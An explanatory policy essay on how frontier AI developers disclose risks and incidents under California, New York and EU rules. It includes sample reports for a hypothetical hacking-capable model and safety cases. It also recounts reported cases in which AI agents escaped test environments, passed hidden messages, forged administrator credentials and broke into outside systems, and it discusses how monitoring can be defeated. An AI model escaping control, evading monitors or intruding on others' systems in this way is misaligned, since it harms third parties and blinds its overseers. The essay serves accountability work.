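Every sentence could appear unchanged in a report on any other model. A reader would not learn that this one can take over a company's network. The company might defend the text as a summary of its assessment, although "worked with outside partners" gives little idea of how much anyone was involved. Vague claims are also hard to prove false. California and New York both prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A state attorney general could argue that leaving out the main finding was misleading, but that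 would be harder than proving a number wrong.

The company could instead write the following. All the numbers are invented.

> - **Scenario:** A criminal group points the model at a payroll software company. Without further human direction, the model breaks in and tampers with an update that thousands of employers install.
> - **Tests:** We built copies of 20 mid-sized company networks, and the model took control of 14 without help. We also built copies of 5 heavily defended infrastructure networks, and it took control of none.
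> - **Effort:** Six security specialists spent five weeks with a version that we had not trained to refuse. In the last week, they raised the number of networks it took over from 11 to 14.
> - **Safeguards:** Customers must prove their identity, and a filter blocks requests that look like attacks. We paid hackers to seek help with an attack, and they succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts, each from a new account.
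> - **Residual risk:** We estimate a chance of between 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 52 that this scenario causes over $1 billion in damage in the year after release. Without safeguards, it would be between 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 21.
> - **Uncertainty:** The upper figure assumes that an attacker gets about three attempts before we shut them out. We know least about how far the damage would spread.
> - **Outside checks:** A security company that we paid repeated 5 of the 20 network tests and got the same results. It did not test the identity checks.
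> - **What would change our decision:** We will suspend access if the model takes control of any heavily defended network, or if more than 15 of 60 attempts get past the safeguards.

The scenario lets possible victims see that they are at risk. A payroll company can then tighten control over its updates, and an employer can test each update on one computer before installing it everywhere.

The model failed against all five heavily defended networks, but a model that could beat 45% of such networks would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). A sceptical reader would ask for tests on more than five. The testers were also still improving the model's score in their last week, so 14 out of 20 is probably not the limit of what it can do.

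The safeguard figures are the most useful part, because a reader can do new calculations with them. Nine successes in 60 is 15% per attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of several succeeds is:

Three attempts: 1 − 0.85^3 ≈ 39%

Ten attempts: 1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%

The company's upper estimate assumes about three attempts. Someone who knows how cheaply criminals buy stolen identity papers might find ten more realistic. Ten attempts would double the chance of getting past the safeguards, raising the upper estimate of the risk from about 1 in 52 to about 1 in 26.

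An insurer can also use the residual risk to calculate an expected loss. A 1 in 52 chance of losing at least $1 billion in a year is an expected annual loss of at least $19 million. The two ranges show that the safeguards cut the upper estimate by a factor of only 2.5. Researchers can use the admission about how far damage would spread to see where better data would help, and insurers may already have some of that data from past attacks.

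The line about outside checks shows what no independent reviewer has examined. The company relies on identity checks to limit repeated attempts, so a regulator should ask about those first. Readers can also hold the company to its conditions for suspending access, or challenge them. The limit of 15 successes in 60 attempts, for example, is too high, because at that rate an attacker with three attempts would get through 58% of the time, far above the company's upper estimate of 40%.

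Both states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest, reasonable estimate that turns out to be wrong does not break the rule against misleading statements. Lawyers may still worry about publishing so many numbers, because a plaintiff in a negligence case could cite the document to show that the company foresaw the harm.

Real disclosures fall between the two samples. In 2026, before releasing a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published detailed test scores and reported a significant leap in hacking ability, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). That is already more informative than the first sample. Anthropic also disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers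 intend, before staff across the company began using it. A phrase such as "rigorous internal review" would have hidden how short that period was. With the figure, a reader can ask whether a day is long enough to catch a model that behaves badly only on long tasks. But Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" is closer to the first sample, because it could cover anything from drafting emails to writing the code that trains the next model.

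### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases for regulators. The author starts with one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that must all be true, and gives evidence for each.

The hypothetical company's main claim might be that selling access to identified businesses, through its own servers, creates no more than a 2% chance per year of a billion-dollar attack. This is true only if criminals rarely get past the identity checks and the filter. It also requires that nobody can steal the weights, since a thief could run the model without a filter, and that the model does not start an attack on its own when a customer gives it an ordinary task.

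The second sample contains evidence for the first of these claims but not the other two, which someone reading only the test results could easily miss. Writing out the argument makes the gap obvious, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a list of tests. A safety case also ties the conclusion to a particular use. If the company later lets customers run the model on their own computers, its filter no longer protects anyone, so the safety case fails even though every test result is still accurate.

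California and New York do not require safety cases. The EU Code comes close, because in its Model Report a company must justify accepting the risk, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. Charnock and colleagues relay a proposal to tie reports on internal use to safety cases. A developer would report whenever a change invalidated its previous argument, with longer reports for larger increases in risk.

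The method's weakness is that its author sets out to prove the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger, and the official review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer could guard against this by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe and publishing that team's best objection beside the company's reply.

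### Disclosing how the company uses its own models

A transparency report mostly covers a model that customers can buy. The company may have used the same model internally for months to write code or generate training data, with fewer restrictions than any customer would face. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure. They include models that the company also sells, since a public model can still do dangerous work internally. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of disclosure.

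The first is capabilities. A developer would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research and programming, and where their abilities differ sharply, such as in hacking. It would also report what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones. Outsiders could then see how fast AI research is speeding up inside the company, and could use an internal model's family to guess what safety training it had. But competitors could learn of a new model long before its release, and might shift computing power towards internal research if they saw the developer doing so. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, with summaries in place of exact amounts of computing power.

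Information about usage covers which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process human experts review, which together show how much damage an error could do. A faulty model is a nuisance if it drafts meeting notes, but if it writes training data it could pass its faults on to its successor. By disclosing this information, the developer risks giving away its methods, or embarrassing itself if people do little checking. Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries cannot fully remove the risk of embarrassment, but argue that a company is better off finding a bad practice before it causes an incident.

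For safety mitigations, the developer would describe its monitoring, how staff have tried to defeat it, and how the models score on tests for unwanted behaviour. Outside experts can use this information to find weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An attacker, or a model trying to avoid detection, could use the same details. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations. A company can usually publish its training principles without exposing a specific weakness, but it should share the exact design of its monitoring only with regulators and trusted evaluators.

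Governance covers prohibited uses, who has access, which behaviour the company watches for, and how it responds when it finds that behaviour. These details help outsiders judge whether a rogue employee could misuse a powerful model or a few executives control it. As with testing, a company that must publish its failings has a reason to stop looking for them. A company may also point to a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own.

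Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four items: the worrying behaviour a company monitors and how it plans to respond, any large difference in ability between its internal and public models, the safeguards on its internal models, and the proportion of training changes that experts review. Only the last requires a number. A company could describe its safeguards simply as "robust monitoring", which repeats the problem of the empty sample, so regulators should also ask for each safeguard's failure rate.

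They also propose reporting every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, because a report tied to a product release can miss months of internal research. This is close to the schedule for the confidential summaries that developers send to California and New York, which are quarterly by default. A developer can set another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. Neither state specifies what a summary must contain. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

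### Choosing the audience for each item

A developer can give the same finding to four audiences in different forms, so it does not have to choose between publishing the finding and hiding it. The following division would suit the hacking-capable model.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Deployers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Who does what, and who gets hurt | Every step, including technical details | Versions that involve their own product | A warning, if they could be the victims |
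| Test results and effort | Success rates, time spent and access given | Full results, methods and sample transcripts | Results on tasks like theirs | Tasks on which the model is unreliable |
| Safeguards | Types and failure rates | Designs and known weaknesses | Which ones come with the model and which they must add | What the filter blocks and who may read their messages |
| Residual risk and uncertainty | The range and the biggest unknown | The calculation behind it | Changes in their own setup that would raise the risk | Little beyond the warnings |
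| Outside checks | Who checked, what they found and what they skipped | Full reports | Same as the public | A link to the public version |
| Internal use | A summary of tasks, oversight and incidents | Details of access, monitoring and failures | Only what affects the product they buy | Nothing separate |
| What would change the decision | The conditions | The conditions and the evidence so far | The conditions and how much notice they would get | Notice when their access changes |

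Deployers have needs that a public report rarely meets. Suppose an accounting firm connects the model to its network and gives it an administrator's password. The developer's filter is designed to catch criminals asking for help with attacks, and may do nothing when an honest employee gives a careless instruction that deletes the firm's records. The developer should tell the firm to limit which passwords the model has and to keep backups, because only the firm can do either. The firm also needs to know that the developer might suspend access, so it can plan for a day without the model. The EU AI Act requires providers to give technical documentation to businesses that build a model into their own products. California and New York leave deployers to rely on the public report or their contracts.

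Users need the shortest disclosure, shown when they can act on it. Someone testing the security of a home router needs to know that the filter may block them and that staff may read conversations it flags, but doesn't need a probability distribution. Warning users matters more when they are the likely victims. If a chatbot can worsen someone's depression, a warning in a 200-page document for regulators will not help that person.

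Developers should usually publish failure rates, even when the method that caused the failures has to stay confidential. Telling the regulator everything and the public almost nothing protects secrets, but it also keeps findings from the payroll companies, insurers and independent researchers who could have acted on them.

### What the developer may withhold

California and New York allow redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety, but not to avoid embarrassment or protect privacy. A developer that wants to redact a user's name or medical details therefore has to rely on another law that requires it. The developer can usually avoid this problem by writing the report without personal information.

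Redactions must also be necessary, which should limit how much the developer removes. The steps that let a hacker past the filter are a strong candidate for redaction because anyone could repeat them, while the number of hackers who got past it is a weak one. The developer must then justify what it removed. "We have removed sensitive information" is barely a justification. A better note would read: "We removed two paragraphs on how testers got past the filter, because others could repeat the method until we repair it. The published failure rate includes these attempts."

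The duty to keep the original for five years preserves evidence for a later investigation or lawsuit, but neither state automatically receives a copy, so a bad redaction could go unnoticed. New York's regulator may make rules requiring more reporting, and the statute specifically mentions sending frameworks to the regulator. The EU Code goes much further by requiring signatories to give the AI Office the whole Model Report, redacting only what national security law requires them to. When they publish a summary, they may leave out commercial secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken safeguards.

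### Can an American state compel these statements?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. A developer could argue that a state therefore may not force it to publish opinions about its product's dangers. The leading test case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and Swift (2026) describes the case as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court.

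Whether such a law survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on how strictly judges examine it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards. By default, courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under the middle standard, laws regulating commercial speech, such as advertising, must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient standard applies to required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most laws pass it.

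In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models on the market, and he applied the middle test. But he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI also argues that the law exposes trade secrets, which it likens to the recipe for Coca-Cola. The law's supporters compare the summaries to an ingredient label. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

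The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, replies that such laws serve the purpose of the First Amendment, because technology companies control the information about how their systems work and the public cannot make informed decisions without it. It therefore wants a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. California also wants a lenient test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* notes that even the middle standard would make it easier for companies to sue and delay legislation.

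A ruling on climate disclosure is a worse sign for SB 53. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it found that requiring reports on climate-related financial risk probably violates the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, since the lower court has not yet decided the merits and either side may ask for a rehearing, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The same appeals court had earlier blocked a California law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children, because the law required businesses to "opine on" those risks.

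None of these rulings concerns SB 53, but the law contains both kinds of requirement. A release date and the extent of an evaluator's involvement are facts, like a factory's emissions. A summary of how a model might contribute to a catastrophe looks more like a climate-risk report. Such a summary is also harder to defend as information for customers, since most victims of a cyberattack would never have bought the model. If courts treat these summaries like climate-risk reports, the parts of a disclosure that matter most for safety will have the weakest legal protection.

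California can reasonably reply that SB 53 does not impose the state's view of what is dangerous, because each developer chooses its own thresholds and summarises its own assessments. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose moderation policies they already had. A safety framework resembles such a policy, although SB 53 also requires large developers to write one if they have none. Letting companies set their own standards makes the law weaker as a safety measure but may help it survive in court.

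Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and to connect disclosures to the product and its use. The hypothetical company can't wait for the courts, because SB 53 already applies. It should publish its test counts, its failure rates and the limits of its outside checks separately from its opinion that the risk is acceptable. That way, readers could still use the facts if a court decided that California may not compel the opinion.

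## Reporting incidents and revising the assessment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models became the first publicly known to have broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Under negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if its general character was predictable, so a court could find the next escape foreseeable even if it involves a different flaw and a different kind of victim.

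A near miss can change an assessment just as much. The EU Code defines one as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its test environment is sound, meaning that a model would get out in 1% of test rounds. It sees a 10% chance that the environment is leaky, with escapes in 20% of rounds. The chance of an escape in the next round is:

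0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9%

Then a model gets out and does no damage. The chance that the environment is leaky is now 0.02 ÷ 0.029, or about 69%. If the developer repairs nothing, the chance of another escape is:

0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.01 ≈ 14%

The escape cost nothing, but the estimate has risen almost fivefold.

### From the first alert to a new estimate

On Monday 5 April 2027, monitoring software at the hypothetical company flags odd traffic from a test of its hacking-capable model. The engineer on duty assumes it is a network fault. On Wednesday morning, a colleague finds that the model left the test environment and read shipping records on a freight company's server.

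Detection took two days longer than it should have because the alert reached someone who did not know what it meant. To contain the problem, the company should now stop every test that uses the same environment, since other copies of the model could take the same route, and cancel any passwords the model obtained. It should also save the logs before anyone rebuilds the system. The European Commission warns in the Code that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be overwritten by the time a company notices the incident.

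Next, staff classify the incident under each law that might apply, and record the time and their reasons. If the incident is reportable, the first report can be short. On California's form, the developer gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. Under the Code, the developer gives more detail, including the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the planned response, but a full analysis of the cause can come later.

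The developer should also tell the freight company on Wednesday, before finishing its investigation, so that the company can change its passwords and check for damage.

That investigation should look for earlier escapes as well as the cause of this one. Staff must then redo the risk assessment, because the company's argument for selling the model assumed that the model would not start an attack on its own, and that assumption is now false. They must also decide whether customers can keep their access. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The law does not expressly require it to correct an old transparency report, but the developer could be accused of misleading the public if it leaves up a claim it knows is wrong.

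### Which incidents are reportable, and how soon

California and New York recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
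4. A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

Under the law, stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only if someone is hurt, and a catastrophic risk is reportable only if it meets the casualty or damage threshold. A model deceiving its developer is therefore the only category that clearly covers an incident with no casualties and modest damage.

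This weakens the most urgent deadline, which in both states gives a developer 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model were loose in a hospital's network and able to switch off ventilators, that might not count as a critical safety incident until a patient was injured, unless the model had deceived its developer. Any responsible company would call the hospital anyway, but the law should not rely on that.

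The deadlines below come from the text of California's law in AGORA, from DWT's analysis of New York's and from the Code.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
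| Both states | Critical safety incident with imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident (New York) or the danger (California) |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
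| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

Under California's wording, a company could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers have classified it as one. New York's wording rules out that argument because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report. Under the Code, a company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

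Suppose the freight company incident were reportable in all three jurisdictions and the colleague traced it at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 7 April. The report would be due in New York by 10 a.m. on Saturday 10 April, in the EU on Monday 12 April and in California on 22 April. New York's regulator might ask whether the reporting period should have begun with the alert on Monday 5 April.

All these reports go to the authorities in confidence, and none of these incident-reporting rules requires the developer to tell the victim. California's officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators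 already use.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team first saw AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, leaving one another messages and reaching the internet during training runs that were supposed to prevent both. The leaders who later ran the security response did not know how significant this was. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing.

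By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. Staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed this to Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI security engineer later said staff had not realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure.

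OpenAI took almost eight weeks to understand what had happened, even though some of its staff had seen the warning signs. It then took one day to make its role public.

Booth (2026) says in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law required OpenAI to report the incident, because the state laws cover only incidents that risk catastrophic harm. This overlooks the deception category in California's law, under which I think a duty to report is arguable. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels and forged administrator credentials, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California's Attorney General could argue that the agents deceived the developer in a way that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that they were trying to cheat on a test, not to mislead the company.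 A duty would also depend on whether the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

If OpenAI had a duty to report and the reporting period began on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. Because such reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

New York's law was not yet in force. Its sponsor, state assembly member Alex Bores, said on X that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure. That version covered cases where a model acted autonomously, without a user requesting it, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's narrower categories.

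In Europe, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July. But Constantin notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal-only model that carried out most of the intrusion. The AI Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market. The argument for a duty to report is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part, if it was on sale there at the time. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post.

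Two more general kinds of American law leave the same gap, because neither bases disclosure on how dangerously a model behaved. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information.

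### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said it did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

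Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear about it until nine days after the email. About two weeks after the email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, following a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that the company had taken too long.

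The government caused some of the delay. But OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach, and then chose a channel that made a slow response likely. A call to the agency's chief information security officer would have avoided the wait in the inbox.

California's law almost certainly did not require a report, since the breach injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though the government may introduce one in 2027. Its privacy law requires organisations to give notice of serious breaches of personal information they hold, which does not fit an outsider's intrusion into aggregate statistics. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August. Even California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email.

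### OpenAI's published list

A third case pushed OpenAI towards regular disclosure. In late August, two outside researchers searching the open web found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. They traced the edits to OpenAI agents that had been using the site as a message board since May, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI had already known about the activity for weeks.

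OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, which called for a conventional response and prompt disclosure. It saw the wiki edits as another example of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, which it had already described in research. That distinction is little use to the people who run the wiki, because they had thousands of unwanted edits to deal with either way.

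On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new voluntary disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By late September, it had notified dozens of third parties, starting with those whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services they may have disrupted (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). The public list had reached 19 cases by 16 October. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

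The list goes beyond what any American law clearly requires, and it gives other developers examples to test against. But the summaries are anonymised, so outsiders can rarely check them, and OpenAI decides what to include. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws would not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". Google, for example, did not confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

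### Should developers have to report near misses?

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach more people. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns and issues alerts. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected.

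AI developers have had a problem like the one at TWA. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic and Meta blamed a faulty setup that let models reach the internet. A confidential alert from the first company to notice would have let the others check their own tests.

Current rules do little to produce such alerts. The Code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident that seems connected to them, after the harm has happened. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, but Congress has not passed it.

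Regulators should require individual reports only when a model gets out of its test environment or enters someone else's system, and accept totals for everything else. Requiring a separate report for every incident could overwhelm them. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a million involved some small breach of the rules, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports.

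Fear of blame is harder to deal with. As with test results, it may lead companies to look less carefully and make staff hesitate to raise an alarm. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that may not stop a plaintiff from using one as evidence. Publishing incidents can also make an open company look worse than a secretive one. Of the 24 public incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference reflects which company published details more than whose models behave worst. Companies shared two further incidents anonymously, which suggests that confidentiality encourages reporting.

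Aviation's solution will not transfer completely. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the details of an incident may reveal which company was involved. Breaking into another company's computers can also be a crime, and aviation's waiver would not cover that. Protection from penalties should therefore apply to prompt reports of escapes that harmed nobody, not to intrusions that a company kept quiet.

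Developers also worry that reports will expose weaknesses that attackers could use. This risk can justify keeping technical details from the public for a while, but not from the owner of the affected system, who may be the only one able to repair it.

If developers had to report any escape from a test environment, harmful or not, within five days, OpenAI would have had to report in early June what its staff saw in late May. A regulator could then have asked why the tests were still running, more than a month before the agents reached Hugging Face.

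## Checking whether a disclosure can be trusted

A regulator who receives an incident report, or a customer who reads a transparency report, usually has little to compare it with except the company's other documents. An outsider with an ordinary account can test some of the claims in these documents, but others concern things that only the company's staff have seen.

### A procedure for reviewers

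A reviewer can work through four questions, each of which tends to need more access than the one before.

The reviewer compares the document with the statute's list and marks each required item as present, missing or redacted. This takes an afternoon and little technical knowledge. A heading alone does not count as an item. For example, California requires a large developer to describe how it approaches the use of outside assessors, and "We consult third parties where appropriate" mentions the subject without describing an approach.

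A reviewer should judge a company's evidence separately from its conclusion, because a company can reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field supported that conclusion.

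**Did the company follow its own framework?** Here the reviewer needs records. Suppose the hypothetical company with the hacking-capable model promises that a person will review every change to its training process. A reviewer can pick 60 changes at random from the log and ask to see the review of each. If staff had skipped 5% of the reviews, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

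With 30 changes, it would be about 79%. The check takes little work, but only someone with access to the log can do it, and staff must not know which changes the reviewer will pick.

For each promise a company makes, a reviewer should ask whether anyone outside the company would notice if it were broken. A customer might notice that a filter had stopped working. If staff ignored security alerts for a month, perhaps a dozen people would know, all of them employees. Sometimes nobody notices, even inside the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, that it had not noticed earlier. The gap made its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. Until Anthropic disclosed the gap, readers had no way to tell that the rating was wrong.

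### Scores for published documents

Several groups have asked the first of these questions about many companies at once. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the quotations supporting it and their reasoning.

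| Part of the framework | What it covers | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting the most risk the company will accept, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and monitoring whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it | 20% | 75% |
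| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

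A score of 18% measures how well a company's framework meets the assessment's criteria, not how safe the company is. The criteria come from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also helped write the assessment, and other experts might choose different ones. The score also depends on how the criteria are weighted. A framework that scores 60% on governance and 10% on risk analysis averages 35% if the two count equally, but 22.5% if risk analysis counts three times as much.

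Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may not do what they have written. A company could double its score by rewriting its framework without changing its practices, while good unwritten practices would earn no credit. The scores are still useful for enforcement, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework but not for dropping a good practice it never committed to.

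*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish about their models, using 100 indicators that cover subjects such as training data, computing power and what happens after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers prepared the other six reports, including Anthropic's. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

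The fall is partly due to a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter, added others and scored some companies for the first time. The index also gives credit for openness on many subjects that have little to do with catastrophe. IBM's lead is not evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's, and IBM does not build the most capable models.

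### What METR found at Anthropic

Someone has to read a company's argument closely to check whether it holds up, preferably with access to material the public cannot see. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* on its models. The report's argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The new report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer.

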